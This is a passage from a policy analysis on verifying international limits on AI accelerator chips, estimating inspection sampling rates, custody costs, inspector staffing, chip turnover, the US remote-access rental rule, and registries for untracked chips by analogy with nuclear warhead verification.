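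The difference in annual flow is even larger. The United States reported dismantling 69 warheads in 2023. In October 2025, Huang predicted that Nvidia would ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin processors by the end of 2026. At two processors per package, that is about ten million packages in roughly two years, or five million a year, from one company.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by sampling. Baker estimated in 2023 that they would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation among 2.5 billion chips. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number of seals the IAEA handled around 2020, when he estimated its work at about 25,000 seals and 2,900 inspections a year.

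His arithmetic is right. The sampling formula used earlier for a single data center gives the same range if 10,000 to 100,000 of the chips are bad and the test is perfect. But 2.5 billion is about 124 times the current number of frontier AI chips, which would have to double seven times to reach it. With today's 20.2 million chips, the range falls to between 464 and about 4,650.

The IAEA's figures have changed much less, and it still carries out close to 3,000 inspections a year. Baker's figures imply that the agency handles eight or nine seals per inspection. At that rate, 4,650 chips would take about 540 inspections, less than a fifth of the IAEA's annual total.

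Other assumptions make the task harder. Baker assumed that the 10,000 chips would run for a year. If newer accelerators are four times as fast, 2,500 could do the same work. If inspectors want to catch a violation within three months, they have to do a year's worth of sampling every quarter.

| Case, with 20.2 million chips | Bad chips | Checks a year for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's larger violation | 100,000 | 464 |
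| Baker's smaller violation | 10,000 | 4,650 |
| Chips four times as fast | 2,500 | 18,600 |
| Faster chips, detection within three months | 2,500 | 74,400 |

The last figure is back within Baker's original range, although the stock is less than a hundredth of the size he assumed. At eight or nine chips per visit, inspectors would need about 8,700 visits, three times as many as the IAEA makes. The true number would probably be lower because inspectors could test more chips per visit at large sites, but an imperfect test would raise it.

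Sampling can't enforce the strictest limits, because inspectors would have to test about 2.7 million chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding one missing cluster of 16. Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore depend on seals, watched exits and intelligence much more than on random checks.

### What custody would cost

Fetter and Garwin's rule of a few percent, taken as 2%, gives a tagging budget of $600 per accelerator, $4,800 for a server of eight and $43,200 for a rack of 72. Seals, a particle tag and even a $200 buddy tag fit easily within those amounts. The budget for the whole stock of 20.2 million chips is about $12 billion.

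Location checks are cheaper still. CSIS estimated that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Across five million accelerators, that is $0.50 to $2.50 per accelerator each year.

Inspectors' time is the larger expense. For the earlier shipment of 128 accelerators from Taiwan to Malaysia, a treaty would require two inspectors at each of five stops: the factory, customs, arrival at the warehouse, departure from the warehouse, and the data center. If each inspector costs $2,000 per stop, including travel, the total would be $20,000, or $156 per accelerator, about 0.5% of its price. For an order of two servers, the same inspections would cost $1,250 per accelerator, or more than 4% of its price. Small orders, the kind that resellers handle most, would therefore exceed the budget.

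Staffing such a system would be difficult even if states agreed to pay. Shipping five million accelerators a year in lots of 128 would take about 39,000 shipments. If each inspector could attend 150 stops a year, the system would need about 2,600 inspectors. Shipping ten full racks at a time would reduce that to about 460. A treaty could therefore set a minimum shipment size, or let buyers of small orders collect them from a few supervised depots.

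By comparison, sampling at data centers looks affordable. The large on-site inspection described earlier cost about $612 per server in interrupted work. At that rate, 4,650 checks would cost operators about $2.8 million a year and 74,400 would cost about $46 million. If each inspection visit cost $50,000, roughly the IAEA's safeguards budget per inspection, 540 visits would add $27 million and 8,700 would add $435 million. Even the larger sum is less than 0.1% of the value of the chips. These estimates support Baker's favorable comparison with the cost of nuclear inspections.

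The costs are much smaller for export controls alone. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Chip Security Act would require about $12 million in federal spending over the first few years. It expected companies' costs to stay below the threshold for a major private-sector mandate, a little over $200 million a year.

### Private owners and rapid turnover

A state can order its army to open a warhead bunker, but most accelerators belong to companies. A treaty would bind only governments, so each would have to pass laws that give inspectors access to private buildings and decide who pays for interrupted work. This is manageable, since international inspectors already visit commercial nuclear plants. Private ownership may even make records harder to falsify, because a government would have to involve several companies.

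Turnover is a harder problem. Warheads stay in service for decades, so a custody record might gain a few entries a year. If accelerators last five years, owners will retire about four million of the present stock each year. Drilling each one for a minute while two inspectors watch would take 67,000 hours, a full year's work for 37 pairs of inspectors. That is feasible at a few large disposal plants, but much less so if the inspectors have to visit thousands of small owners.

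### Rented computing power

Physical custody cannot control who uses a chip because, unlike a warhead, a chip can be rented and used over the internet without being moved.

The new US rental rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by using data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers already providing that much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses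 for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unconnected data centers, without any data center crossing the threshold.

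To catch this, the authorities would have to combine customer records from different cloud companies. A chip registry could add a field for customers, but it would rely on contracts, bills and identity checks, which shell companies can falsify more easily than a device key. CSIS compares the task to banking, where the law requires banks to verify their customers' identities. Identifying the customer would still not reveal what the chips were computing, which methods such as Shavit's snapshots are meant to determine.

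Nvidia has said it will apply the rental rule worldwide, and it supports putting the rule into law. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure meant for the defense bill, also covers remote access.

### Chips already in use

Any registry would start with millions of chips that have no custody history, including the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would cover some of them when they changed hands, because it applies to transfers within a foreign country. It would miss chips that stayed with the same owner or that smugglers sold secretly.

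Inspectors can check a declaration of AI chips against outside records, which they can't do for warheads because only the host knows how many it built. Chip designers and server makers outside China have sales records and, for recent models, certificates for every device key. A government could ask Nvidia for a list of every H100 it has made, have owners declare theirs by a deadline, and compare the two lists. The undeclared serial numbers would belong to chips that were lost, destroyed without a record, or smuggled.

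Owners could enroll most working chips remotely by having each chip sign a challenge. If inspectors instead spent five minutes at each of the roughly 2.5 million servers needed to hold the whole stock, the job would take about 210,000 hours, or a year's work for 117 inspectors. Enrollment would establish where each chip was on the day it was enrolled, but not where it had been before.

Owners of smuggled chips would not register them, so the registry would need a way to make unlisted chips less useful. Nvidia could refuse to repair them or supply software updates, and licensed brokers could refuse to buy them. These penalties would lower the chips' resale value, but the chips would keep running. The penalties would also not affect Huawei's chips. Huawei's production records are in China, so a foreign inspector would have only the host's declaration to start from.
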